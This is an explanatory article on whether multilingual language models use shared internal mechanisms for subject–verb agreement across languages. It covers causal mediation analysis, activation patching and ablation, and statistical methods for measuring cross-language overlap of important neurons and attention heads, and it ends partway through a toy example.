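# Do language models use the same mechanism for subject–verb agreement in different languages? The causal evidence

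## What is subject–verb agreement, and how do language models handle it in many languages?

Subject–verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches its subject in number (singular or plural), and in many languages also in person or gender. For example, English speakers write "the author laughs" but "the authors laugh". Multilingual language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from text in many languages, usually follow this rule too, in languages such as English, French and German. It is less clear whether they use one set of internal parts for every language or a separate set for each. Researchers have tried to find out by changing those parts and observing the effect on the verb.

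### Agreement across languages

Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, wrote agreement tests for English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian. In their simplest sentences the verb comes right after the subject:

| Language | Sentence | Word for word | Ungrammatical verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The surgeons laugh | | laughs (singular) |
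| French | Le pilote parle | the pilot speaks | parlent (plural) |
| German | Der Schriftsteller spricht | the writer speaks | sprechen (plural) |
| Russian | Врачи говорят (vrachi govoryat) | doctors speak | говорит, govorit (singular) |

The French verb forms *parle* and *parlent* sound the same, but language models work on written text, where the spelling distinguishes them.

These sentences make the four languages look more alike than they are. All the subjects are in the third person, and there a singular–plural contrast exists in all four. The full present tense is another matter, as the forms of "speak" in English, Spanish and Swedish show. They come from Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*:

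| Subject | English | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | speak | hablo | talar |
| you (one person) | speak | hablas | talar |
| he, she | speaks | habla | talar |
| we | speak | hablamos | talar |
| you (several) | speak | habláis | talar |
| they | speak | hablan | talar |

In the present tense, English verbs change form only in the third person singular, apart from the irregular verb "be". Spanish has a different ending for each combination of person and number, so a Spanish verb can be wrong in number, in person or in both. After *tú* ("you", one person), the correct form is *cocinas* ("cook"); *cocináis* has the wrong number, *cocino* has the wrong person, and *cocinan* has both wrong. Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Chinese verbs do not change with the subject in the present tense. These languages are a useful comparison because a model writing them does not have to choose a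 verb ending to match the subject.

Agreement also depends on tense. In English, "eat" and "eats" both become "ate" in the past tense, so the contrast disappears. Russian past-tense verbs mark gender instead of person: *on govoril* is "he spoke", *ona govorila* "she spoke", and *oni govorili* "they spoke". In one of French's compound tenses, the participle also agrees with the subject in gender, but only when the auxiliary is *être*. "They went up", said of women, is *elles sont montées*, with a feminine plural ending on the participle. The participle has no such ending in *elles ont monté*, where the auxiliary is *avoir*.

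In some languages, agreement can be optional. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-part definition of agreement that can be applied automatically to more than a hundred languages. The subject and verb must both carry a feature, such as number, and changing that feature on one of them must make the sentence ungrammatical. Turkish fails the second condition for plural subjects. "The boys are walking" can be *oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, or *oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one. In the annotated texts that Jumelet and colleagues counted, a plural subject before its verb had a plural verb about 99% of the time in Dutch and 16% of the time in Turkish.

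Agreement varies somewhat between languages. An English present-tense verb marks one distinction, a Spanish verb marks several, and a Russian past-tense verb marks the subject's gender, which English verbs don't mark. A model might well handle number the same way in every language but handle person or gender differently in each. Third-person number is the easiest to compare because so many languages mark it.

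### Attractors and minimal pairs

"The surgeons laugh" is a weak test of grammar, because a program could pass it by making the verb agree with the noun just before it. That program would fail on "the doctor near the cars observes it", where the subject is singular but the noun just before the verb is plural. A noun like "cars", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. To get the verb right, a model has to use the structure of the sentence, in which "near the cars" only describes the doctor.

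A program that always matched the verb to the first noun of the sentence would also produce "observes". Sentences with relative clauses can rule out this shortcut. In "the farmer that the parents love swims", the subject of "love" is "the parents" and the subject of "swims" is "the farmer". Matching each verb to the nearest noun gives the right form of "love" but the wrong form of "swim", and matching each to the first noun does the reverse. A model that gets both verbs right over many such sentences is pairing verbs with their subjects in some way. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues generated their sentences from small grammars because sentences from real text often contain other hints about the verb, which a model can use without analyzing the structure.

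Languages also differ in how they mark the subject. In German *der Senator, den die Tänzer mögen, spricht* ("the senator whom the dancers like speaks"), the word *den* shows that the senator is the object of "like" and the dancers are its subject. Russian nouns usually have a case ending that marks their role. English has few case distinctions beyond pronoun pairs like "he" and "him", and relies mostly on word order. A model could therefore use case endings to find the subject in one language and word order in another, and produce the correct verb form in both.

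Researchers test agreement with minimal pairs, which are two sentences or prompts that differ only in the feature under test. Sometimes the verb differs ("the doctor near the cars observes" against "observe") and the question is which version the model finds more probable. The model passes if

p(observes | context) > p(observe | context),

where the context is the rest of the sentence, or the part of it that the model can see. In other experiments the subject differs ("the doctor near the cars" against "the doctors near the cars"), and the researcher follows what this one change does inside the model.

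### Inside a multilingual model

A multilingual model usually learns from one large mixture of texts, often without language labels. A tokenizer first cuts each text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. In Spanish examples from Gidi and colleagues, *meto* ("I put") becomes *met* and *o*, and *metes* ("you put") becomes *met* and *es*, so the ending is a separate token. But *conozco* ("I know") becomes *con*, *oz* and *co*, while *conoces* ("you know") becomes *con* and *oces*, so the two forms are split at different points. The same grammatical contrast may therefore appear in an ending in one language and in a whole word in another.

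A masked model, such as mBERT (the multilingual version of Google's BERT) or Meta's XLM-R, learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. An autoregressive model, such as Meta's XGLM and Llama or Google's Gemma, learns to predict the next token from the text before it. The familiar chatbots use autoregressive models. This difference affects the agreement task. Mueller and colleagues point out that in "the farmers that the lawyer likes smile.", a masked model may use the full stop to identify the hidden word just before it as the main-clause verb, which agrees with "farmers". An autoregressive model has to predict the verb without seeing the full stop.

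Both kinds are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in mBERT), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 in mBERT). A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron". Each of these parts reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it to what is already there. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, its state after a given layer is simply a sum:

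state after layer L = initial token vector + every update from layers 1 to L.

From the final state the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and from the scores the probabilities.

An attention head moves information between token positions, while the feed-forward block processes each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes an autoregressive model's residual stream as the only channel through which the model's parts communicate across layers and positions, with attention heads reading the current and all earlier positions. In a masked model, attention heads can also read later positions.

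For agreement, this means that attention must carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. After an autoregressive model processes "the doctor near the cars", it predicts the next token at the last position, which holds the attractor "cars". The singular subject, "doctor", is three tokens earlier (if every word is one token). An attention head, or a chain of heads passing through the words between, has to bring the singular signal forward, and that signal has to outweigh the plural signal already at "cars". In a masked model, the number must reach the position of the masked verb. Feed-forward blocks can sharpen or convert the signal at either end, but they cannot move it between positions.

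The word "neuron" has two meanings in this literature. A layer-output neuron is one coordinate of the vector that a layer passes on. In mBERT, the initial vector and the outputs of the 12 layers make 13 vectors of 768 coordinates each, or 9,984 such neurons for each token position. An MLP neuron is one inner element of a layer's feed-forward block. It activates to the degree that the incoming vector fits some pattern, and then adds its own fixed update to the stream. A layer-output neuron combines contributions from many parts, including all the earlier layers, and an MLP neuron is a single contributor. The "agreement neurons" in two studies can therefore be different kinds of things. Below, "unit" means any single part that a study tests, whether a neuron of either kind or an attention head.

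### One solution or several?

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, ask whether a model encodes agreement separately for each language or shares it across languages. At one extreme, the same heads carry the subject's number to the verb in French, German and Russian, and the same neurons represent "plural" in all three. At the other, each language has its own heads and neurons, and the French ones have no effect on the form of a German verb.

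Complete sharing is hardly possible, since *parlent* and *sprechen* are different tokens and some part of the model has to select the French or the German one. But a model could have shared units to find the subject and its number, and separate units for each language to produce the verb form. It could also have a few shared units at every stage among many that serve only one language, or share units between French and Spanish but not between French and Finnish. Gidi and colleagues argue that if the computation is shared, an explanation or intervention worked out in one language may carry over to others, and that if each language has its own, it may fail in the others.

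Good scores in every language cannot show whether a model uses the same mechanism for all of them, because a score measures only which verb form the model prefers. Suppose someone combined separate models, each trained on one language, and added a switch that detects the prompt's language and selects the matching model. Jumelet and colleagues include a collection of such single-language models, called Goldfish, in their tests. The combined system could score as well as a single multilingual model, even though its languages would share nothing except the switch.

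Uneven scores don't show whether a model uses the same mechanism across languages either. A model might do well in English and badly in Russian because it has two mechanisms, one of them poor, or equally because it has one mechanism that receives worse input in Russian, where the tokenizer may have split the nouns and verbs into unhelpful pieces.

A more tempting piece of evidence comes from probes. A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers that its parts produce on a given input. In the simplest version it takes the vector r at some token and computes

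p(singular | r) = σ(θ · r + b),

where the weights θ and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If probes can tell singular from plural in thirty languages, the model's activations contain number in thirty languages. But a separate probe for each language may be reading a different place each time, so their success is no sign of sharing.

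A probe trained on French activations that also works on German ones is more informative, because it shows that the model represents number similarly in the two languages. But the model may not use the information the probe detects when it chooses the verb. The vector for "doctors" would contain number anyway, because number is part of the word's identity. The model also needs number for other purposes, such as choosing a later pronoun ("they" or "he"). The probe would be just as accurate if French and German shared a representation of number that the model used for pronouns but had separate mechanisms for verbs.

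Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, distinguish functional encodings, which the model relies on for its prediction, from spurious ones, from which a probe can extract the property although the model may not use it. They argue that a property must be readable for the model to use it, but that being readable is not sufficient. A powerful probe may also learn to work out the property itself from other information in the vector. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a study of probes for truthfulness, inspecting the probe's weights does not help either, because the features that line up best with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's output. Finding out whether a German verb depends on the grammatical number that a French probe has located requires changing that number inside the model and checking whether *spricht*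 changes to *sprechen*.

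## How can an experiment show that a unit causes the choice of verb form?

To test whether a neuron or attention head affects the verb, researchers change its activation while the model processes a sentence and compare the probabilities of the verb forms with and without the change. They often use causal mediation analysis, which James Robins, Sander Greenland and Judea Pearl developed to work out how a cause produces its effect. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, because part of the drug's effect passes through it.

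Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models to study gender bias. A change to the input takes the place of the drug, the model's word probabilities are the outcome, and a neuron or attention head is the mediator. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They then measured how much of such a change passed through individual neurons and heads. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence with and without the change, but they can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it.

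### The total effect and the natural indirect effect

For agreement, the outcome is a ratio of two verb probabilities:

y = p(wrong verb form) / p(right verb form).

After "the doctor near the cars", the right verb form is "observes" and the wrong form is "observe". If y is below 1, the model gives the right form the higher probability. The intervention on the input changes the subject from "doctor" to "doctors" and leaves the attractor "cars" unchanged. "Observe" is now correct but stays in the numerator of the ratio, so y should rise above 1.

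Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Run | p(observe) | p(observes) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the doctor near the cars" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| the same, with one neuron's value taken from the plural sentence | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "the doctors near the cars" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |

The total effect (TE) is the relative change in y when the subject itself changes:

TE = y(subject swapped) / y(original) − 1 = 9 / 0.25 − 1 = 35.

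The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the relative change when only one unit changes. To measure it, the researcher runs the plural sentence and records the neuron's activation, then runs the singular sentence with that recorded value in place of the neuron's own. The later layers compute from the altered value as usual. Averaging over sentences and verbs gives

NIE = mean of [ y(one unit swapped) / y(original) − 1 ].

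For the single sentence in the table, this is 0.50 / 0.25 − 1 = 1. "Observes" is still more probable, at 0.30 to 0.15, but the swap doubles the probability of the plural form relative to the singular. A positive NIE means that the neuron normally favors the agreeing form, and a negative NIE means that it favors the other form. Mueller and colleagues (2022) explain that the effect is "natural" because the new value is one that the neuron takes on a real sentence, unlike a preset constant such as 0. Swapping every neuron at once gives the total effect. Positive and negative effects can cancel, so a model with a small total effect may still contain neurons with large individual effects.

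The NIE gives increases in y more weight than decreases. Doubling y counts as +1 and halving it as −0.5, so a neuron that doubles y in one sentence and halves it in another gets an average of +0.25. The NIE also has no upper limit, so a few sentences with very large changes can dominate the mean. A logarithmic measure avoids this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favor the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, which equals −ln y here. Doubling y always lowers that difference by 0.69, and halving y raises it by the same amount.

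### Zero ablation, mean ablation and activation patching

The swap in the NIE is a case of activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its value on another input. Ablation needs no second input. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some set of texts. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 8 when the subject is singular and 10 when it is plural. On the singular sentence, the three methods do the following:

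| Method | New value | What a change in the verb suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The verb depends on something that the neuron carries |
| Mean ablation | 9, if the average covers only these two sentences | The verb depends on how the neuron varies between inputs |
| Activation patching | 10 | The verb depends on the neuron's difference between singular and plural |

It is tempting to think of zero ablation as removing the neuron's information about number. For this neuron it does something else, since 0 is further from the plural value than 8 is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale:

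λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

Here v is the new value, m is the midpoint of the two natural activations (9), and Δ is the other sentence's activation minus this one's (10 − 8 = 2). An untouched neuron has λ = 1, one with no information about number has λ = 0, and a fully swapped one has λ = −1. Zero ablation gives λ = 9, so it makes the singular signal nine times as strong. The model might then prefer "observes" even more, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron works against agreement.

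Mean ablation gives λ = 0 here because the average covers one singular and one plural sentence. If we averaged over ordinary text, where most words are not subjects, the neuron's average might be 2, and λ would be 7. In a study of true/false judgments rather than agreement, Ahmad and colleagues found that both kinds of ablation give a different λ for every pair of prompts.

Patching also lets experimenters choose which information changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where it handles the language. Zeroing the same parts would disturb both. This matters for comparisons between languages because a neuron that identifies the text as French could be essential for producing *parlent* and still have nothing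 to do with number. A patch between two French sentences that differ only in the subject's number keeps the language the same.

### States that the model never enters

If a neuron's activation is always between 8 and 10, setting it to 0 (zero ablation) puts the model in a state that no sentence produces. The later layers weren't trained on such states, so their output may reveal little about normal processing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, writes that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled, except for units whose default value is 0. Replacing activations with their averages can also produce an unnatural state. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is inside the circle, at a combination that never occurs.

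Patching gives a neuron a value that does occur in normal sentences, but perhaps never alongside the values of the other neurons. After a single-neuron swap in mBERT, one coordinate of the vector has its plural value and the other 767 have their singular ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric proof of the problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two neurons' joint activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But it could activate a pathway that normal sentences never use, and that pathway might happen to produce the expected verb.

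Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often an intervention's success depends on pushing later MLP neurons outside their normal range. They used agreement prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet" and a similar task with pronouns. After an intervention had changed the model's answer, they forced these neurons back into the range they occupy on normal prompts with that answer, and checked whether the new answer remained. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of mostly English models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on agreement for one method, which searches for an effective direction after excluding the main directions in which natural activations vary.

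These interventions replaced or shifted whole vectors, so the figures don't apply directly to single neurons. The check can also miss strange combinations of individually normal values. Still, the figures suggest that ordinary patches are fairly safe in this respect and that interventions found by optimization need more scrutiny.

### Units that can replace one another

Testing units one at a time can miss some of the important ones. In an example Mueller borrows from philosophy, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so testing each rock separately would wrongly suggest that neither caused the break.

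Similarly, suppose that neurons A and B both signal a singular subject, and that the model writes "observes" if at least one of them does. In the singular sentence, giving either neuron alone its plural value has no effect, because the other still signals "singular". Both therefore have an NIE of zero, although together they determine the verb. The reverse patch finds them, because giving either neuron alone its singular value in the plural sentence is enough to produce "observes". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that patching one unit can flip a decision even when no single ablation can.

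It isn't clear how common full redundancy is. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model. He expected the contributions of several units to usually add up, in which case each unit has a measurable effect.

Partial compensation is better documented. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, so other parts of the model have made up about 0.3.

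Ahmad and colleagues argue that such parts oppose the unit's signal all the time, rather than becoming active when the unit fails, and that their opposition disappears when the signal does. In four models, the contributions of 68 of the 81 downstream components that they tested varied in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these worked against it. On either account, ablating a single unit can make it look less important than it is. This can also distort comparisons between languages. If a model stores number redundantly in French but not in German, a list of the neurons most important for French may omit some that the model uses for both languages.

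### Verbs in general, or number?

Some units may help the model to predict that a verb comes next, whether singular or plural. Suppose that zeroing such a unit reduces p(observes) from 0.40 to 0.04 and p(observe) from 0.10 to 0.01. Both probabilities fall tenfold, so y stays at 0.25 and the measured effect on agreement is zero. The main advantage of comparing two forms of the same verb is that it rules out such units, which someone who looked only at p(observes) might mistake for agreement units.

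The ratio can mislead when an intervention damages the model. If both probabilities fall to 0.01, y rises from 0.25 to 1 and the effect is 3, larger than the neuron's effect in the first example. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the individual probabilities. There is stronger evidence that the unit causes the choice of verb form if the model switches to "observe" after a singular subject and to "observes" after a plural one. General damage might make the two forms equally likely, or push the model towards the more common one, but it is unlikely to produce both switches.

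### LSTMs: ablating one unit at a time

The first detailed study of agreement units used an LSTM, a type of network that transformers have largely replaced. An LSTM reads one word at a time. Each of its units has a memory cell, with gates that control whether the cell keeps its content, takes in new content and passes it on. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an English LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the model still gave the correct verb form the higher probability, using 600 sentences for each combination of sentence type and grammatical number.

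Two units stood out, number 776 and number 988. In the table, which gives accuracy in percent, a dash means a drop of less than 10 points:

| Words before the verb | Intact model | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
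| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, which is good evidence that they carry number. General damage to verb prediction should have caused errors with both kinds of subject. A drift towards the more common verb form can't explain the results either. In English that is usually the plural, which is also the infinitive, so a drift could explain wrong plural verbs after "The boy near the cars" but not wrong singular verbs after "The boys near the car".

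The first two rows of the table show a real case of redundancy. The model still chose the correct verb form in "The boys greet" whichever single unit was ablated, because other units also stored number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these units, which stored the number of the most recent noun and so were wrong when that noun was an attractor with a different number from the subject. Zeroing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten units did.

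They also found a unit, number 1150, whose activity rose at the subject, stayed high until the verb and then dropped. Its connections to units 776 and 988 were exceptionally strong, and had the signs needed to keep the subject's number stored in those units without interference from other nouns. This LSTM seems to have handled agreement one way when the verb was close to its subject and another way when it was far away.

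### English transformers: adjacent and separated subjects

Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied Vig and colleagues' method to agreement, and the definitions of TE and NIE above are theirs. The models they tested are also old now. They were five sizes of GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet, all trained on English. The units were layer-output neurons. The study used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures, the verb directly follows its subject ("The athlete confuses"). In others, adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause come between them ("The mother behind the cars approves").

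When subject and verb were adjacent, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. Such numbers are easier to grasp with another form of the definition:

TE = 1 / (y for the singular subject × y for the plural subject) − 1.

If the model's preference is equally strong for both subjects, a TE of 1,000 means that the right verb form is about 32 times as likely as the wrong one, and a TE of 5,000 means that it is about 71 times as likely. Adverbs between subject and verb raised the TE, and phrases containing another noun lowered it. Larger models did not consistently have larger TEs. In models with random weights the TEs were close to zero, so the effects come from training.

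Finlayson and colleagues averaged the natural indirect effect (NIE) over the 5% of neurons in each layer where it was highest. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the NIE followed two patterns. When the subject and verb were adjacent, it kept rising towards the top layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, it peaked at the initial word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They concluded that these models have two agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet showed the second pattern for every structure, perhaps because its training involves many different word orders.

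The evidence for two mechanisms is weaker than it looks. Vig and colleagues made the swap at the noun in their neuron experiments. If the agreement experiments also made it at the subject, part of the contrast follows from how transformers work. In "The athlete", the subject is also the last word, so its vector in the top layer directly determines the verb. In "The mother behind the cars", the model predicts the verb at "cars". No attention head comes after the top layer to carry information from "mother" to "cars", so a swap at "mother" in that layer can have no effect, whatever the mechanism. The peak in the upper-middle layers is more informative, since it suggests that attention heads pick up the subject's number around that point. Mueller and colleagues accept that the model may have a single mechanism and use its result differently depending on the sentence.

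Finlayson and colleagues also tested attention heads in the small version of GPT-2, where patching and ablation gave different results. Patching produced small positive and negative effects that roughly canceled out and may have been noise. Ablating heads by zeroing them gave more consistent results, and zeroing one head in the lowest layer always had a strong effect. But that head always attended to the second word of the prompt, and another in a low layer always attended to the fifth. Such heads may be important for reasons unrelated to grammatical number.

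Heads may still play a part in agreement despite the weak patching results. Vig and colleagues' version of the method replaces a head's attention weights, which determine which words it takes information from. A head that carries number to the verb could attend to the subject in both sentences and copy "singular" from one and "plural" from the other. Swapping its attention weights would then change almost nothing. Replacing the head's output would reveal its role, and some later studies of multilingual models do this, measuring how much of the correct preference each head restores.

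## How is sharing between languages measured?

Patching or ablation gives each unit one score in French and another in German, for how much the verb depends on it. Researchers then have to compare the two sets of scores. The right comparison depends on what "shared mechanism" means, and it can mean three things:

- The same units matter in both languages.
- Those units do the same job in both languages.
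- The number signal from one language works in the other.

None of these guarantees another. An attention head might matter in French because it carries the subject's number to the verb, and in German because it reads the case endings that show which noun is the subject. Ablating it would cause errors in both languages, although it does a different job in each. Another head might carry number to the verb in both languages but write "plural" along a different direction of the residual stream in each, so a French plural signal would have no effect on a German verb. A head can also do the same job in both languages but seem to matter only in French, if German has a backup head that compensates when it is ablated.

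A signal can also carry over between languages when the model uses different units for each. For example, one head might supply the subject's number in French and another in German, but both might write it along the same direction, which the same later neurons read. Changing the residual stream along that direction would then change the verb in both languages. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, raise this problem for research on English questions and relative clauses, where interventions on the residual stream may fail to separate mechanisms that use different heads or feed-forward blocks but produce similar vectors.

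Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, changed the grammatical number of Spanish verbs by adding a direction derived from English sentences to the output of one attention head. Because the model adds each head's output to the residual stream, this could have worked even if the head did nothing for Spanish agreement. A separate patching experiment showed that the head matters in Spanish too.

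### Overlap and chance

The simplest way to check whether the same units matter is to rank all units in each language, take the top k from each ranking and count how many appear on both lists. Some will do so by luck. If the model has N units and the lists are unrelated, each of the k French units has a probability of k/N of being on the German list, so

expected overlap = k × k/N = k²/N.

With N = 1,000 and k = 50, the overlap expected by chance is 2.5 units, or 5% of a list. If the lists share 10 units, the observed overlap is 20%, and the fold enrichment, which is the observed overlap divided by the expected one, is 10 / 2.5 = 4. An overlap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Even so, the sharing is not extensive, since 40 of the top 50 French units are missing from the German list.

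When more than two languages are compared, fold enrichment can be very large even if few neurons are shared. de Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, took the top 100 of 768 neurons in each of five languages. The number expected on all five lists by chance is 768 × (100/768)⁵, or about 0.03, so three shared neurons give an enrichment of more than 100.

### Which units belong in N?

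The formula k²/N is valid only if every unit is equally likely to be on the list, which is not the case if agreement depends mainly on a few layers. With k = 100 and all of mBERT's 9,984 layer-output neurons as N, the expected overlap is 1 neuron. But if the top neurons in both languages are all in layer 8, two random sets of 100 from that layer's 768 neurons would share 13 on average. This is a 13-fold enrichment over the whole-model figure, but it shows only that both languages use layer 8. Testing whether they use the same neurons within the layer requires N = 768. De Varda and Marelli restricted their comparison to one layer for this reason.

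Because layers only add to the residual stream, a given coordinate often has similar values in neighboring layers. If French and German share one important coordinate, it may appear several times on both languages' lists of important neurons and count as several shared neurons.

Mueller and colleagues took the top 30 neurons across all layers of mBERT. They put the probability that two random lists share at least one neuron at about 8.6%. On average, two random lists would share 0.09 neurons, or 1.2 if all the important neurons were clustered in one layer. They also found almost no overlap in an mBERT with random weights, so the architecture alone is unlikely to produce the overlap in the trained model. This test doesn't rule out an effect of clustering, because an untrained model has no agreement layers for the neurons to cluster in.

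Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, checked whether some neurons might appear on every list just because their activations are unusually large or variable. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random and looked for the neurons that best separated the two groups. The top 1% of neurons from each half of these data overlapped by about 1%, as expected by chance.

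### The split-half ceiling

Even two lists for the same language rarely overlap completely, because the scores come from a limited number of sentences. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats such results as statistical estimates and measures how much they change with a new sample. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), one method for finding circuits (sets of units and connections that carry out a task) gives significantly different results on different samples from the same source.

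The overlap between two halves of one language's data is therefore a practical upper limit on the overlap between languages. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split 1,000 English sentence pairs into halves and ranked the neurons on each half. The two lists had 63% to 95% of their neurons in common, depending on the phenomenon.

Suppose the two halves share 60% within French and within German, and French and German share 45% with each other. That 45% is less than half of each list, but three-quarters of the overlap within each language. If the overlap within each language were 95%, the same 45% would point to much larger differences between the languages.

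The ceiling is only approximate. Half the data gives a noisier ranking than all of it, so the comparison between languages should use halves too. The two halves of one language's data may also share sentence templates, which can make the ceiling too high. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that different templates for a task activate distinct circuits.

### Correlation between importance maps

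A top-k list doesn't show how much more important one unit is than another. Gidi and colleagues instead keep the patching score of every attention head. They map each language's scores by layer and head, then compute the Pearson correlation between two languages' maps. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

A few strong heads can dominate this correlation. For example, in a model with 100 heads, one head might score 0.5 in both languages, while nine others score 0.1 only in French, another nine score 0.1 only in German, and the rest score 0 in both. The correlation is 0.72, which looks like substantial sharing, but the top-10 lists have only one head in common, the number expected by chance (10²/100). Both measures are correct, because the languages share their most important head and none of the weaker ones.

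Rank correlation has the opposite weakness. It gives every unit's position equal weight, although most units are nearly irrelevant and noise determines their order. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov criticize it for this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), and Gidi and colleagues found it noisier than Pearson correlation. Gidi and colleagues preferred Pearson partly because it separated strong from weak overlap most clearly. Choosing a measure for that reason can exaggerate a pattern, but they found the broad pattern with other measures too.

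Gidi and colleagues also take absolute values before comparing maps, so their correlation measures whether the same heads matter in both languages, but not whether those heads have the same effect. A head that scores +0.5 in French and −0.5 in German counts as a perfect match, although it promotes the correct verb form in one language and opposes it in the other.

### Testing the job and the signal

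To compare heads' functions, Gidi and colleagues measure how much attention each head on both languages' top-20 lists gives to the subject pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. Similar proportions are some evidence of a similar function, but two heads can attend to the same pronoun and copy different information from it.

Hanna and colleagues tested whether a whole circuit for one task also works for another in a small English model. They kept the circuit's activations, replaced those outside it with activations from the other half of a minimal pair, and measured how much of the model's original preference remained. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") had an overlap of 0.58. On the capital task, the category circuit achieved 61% of the capital circuit's performance. On the category task, the capital circuit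 achieved only 20% of the category circuit's performance.

Across all their tasks, overlap and transfer were strongly correlated (0.86), but mainly because of the very low and very high overlaps. Moderate overlaps predicted little about transfer. Similarly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with an overlap as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs.

Cross-language interventions test the signal more directly. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, use minimal pairs in one language to learn a direction that controls the verb's number. They then take a minimal pair in another language and exchange the two sentences' values along that direction, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. If a is the direction (with length 1), b the vector to change and s the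 vector from the other sentence, the new vector is

b + (s · a − b · a) a.

Their score is ln(y after / y before), the logarithm of the factor by which the verb ratio y changes. They divide the score in the new language by the score in the original one. If a French direction scores 4 in French and 3 in German, the result is 0.75. This may understate the sharing, because German verbs could be harder to change. If the best German direction also scored 3 in German, the French direction would work as well in German as the best German one.

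As controls, Boguraev and colleagues checked whether the same interventions affected other constructions, or the choice between unrelated words such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car". A direction for grammatical number should affect neither. A learned direction can fit its training sentences too closely, which weakens transfer even if the mechanism is the same.

### Two toy cases

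Overlap can be at chance even when the mechanism is identical. Suppose French and German use the same number direction, spread evenly across 1,000 neurons, so that each neuron has a true effect of 0.010 in both languages. With a limited number of sentences, the measured effects range from 0.008 to 0.012, and the top 50 neurons in each language are those with the largest positive measurement errors. Because these errors are independent between the languages, the two lists share about 2.5 neurons, the number expected by chance, and the correlation between the maps is near zero.

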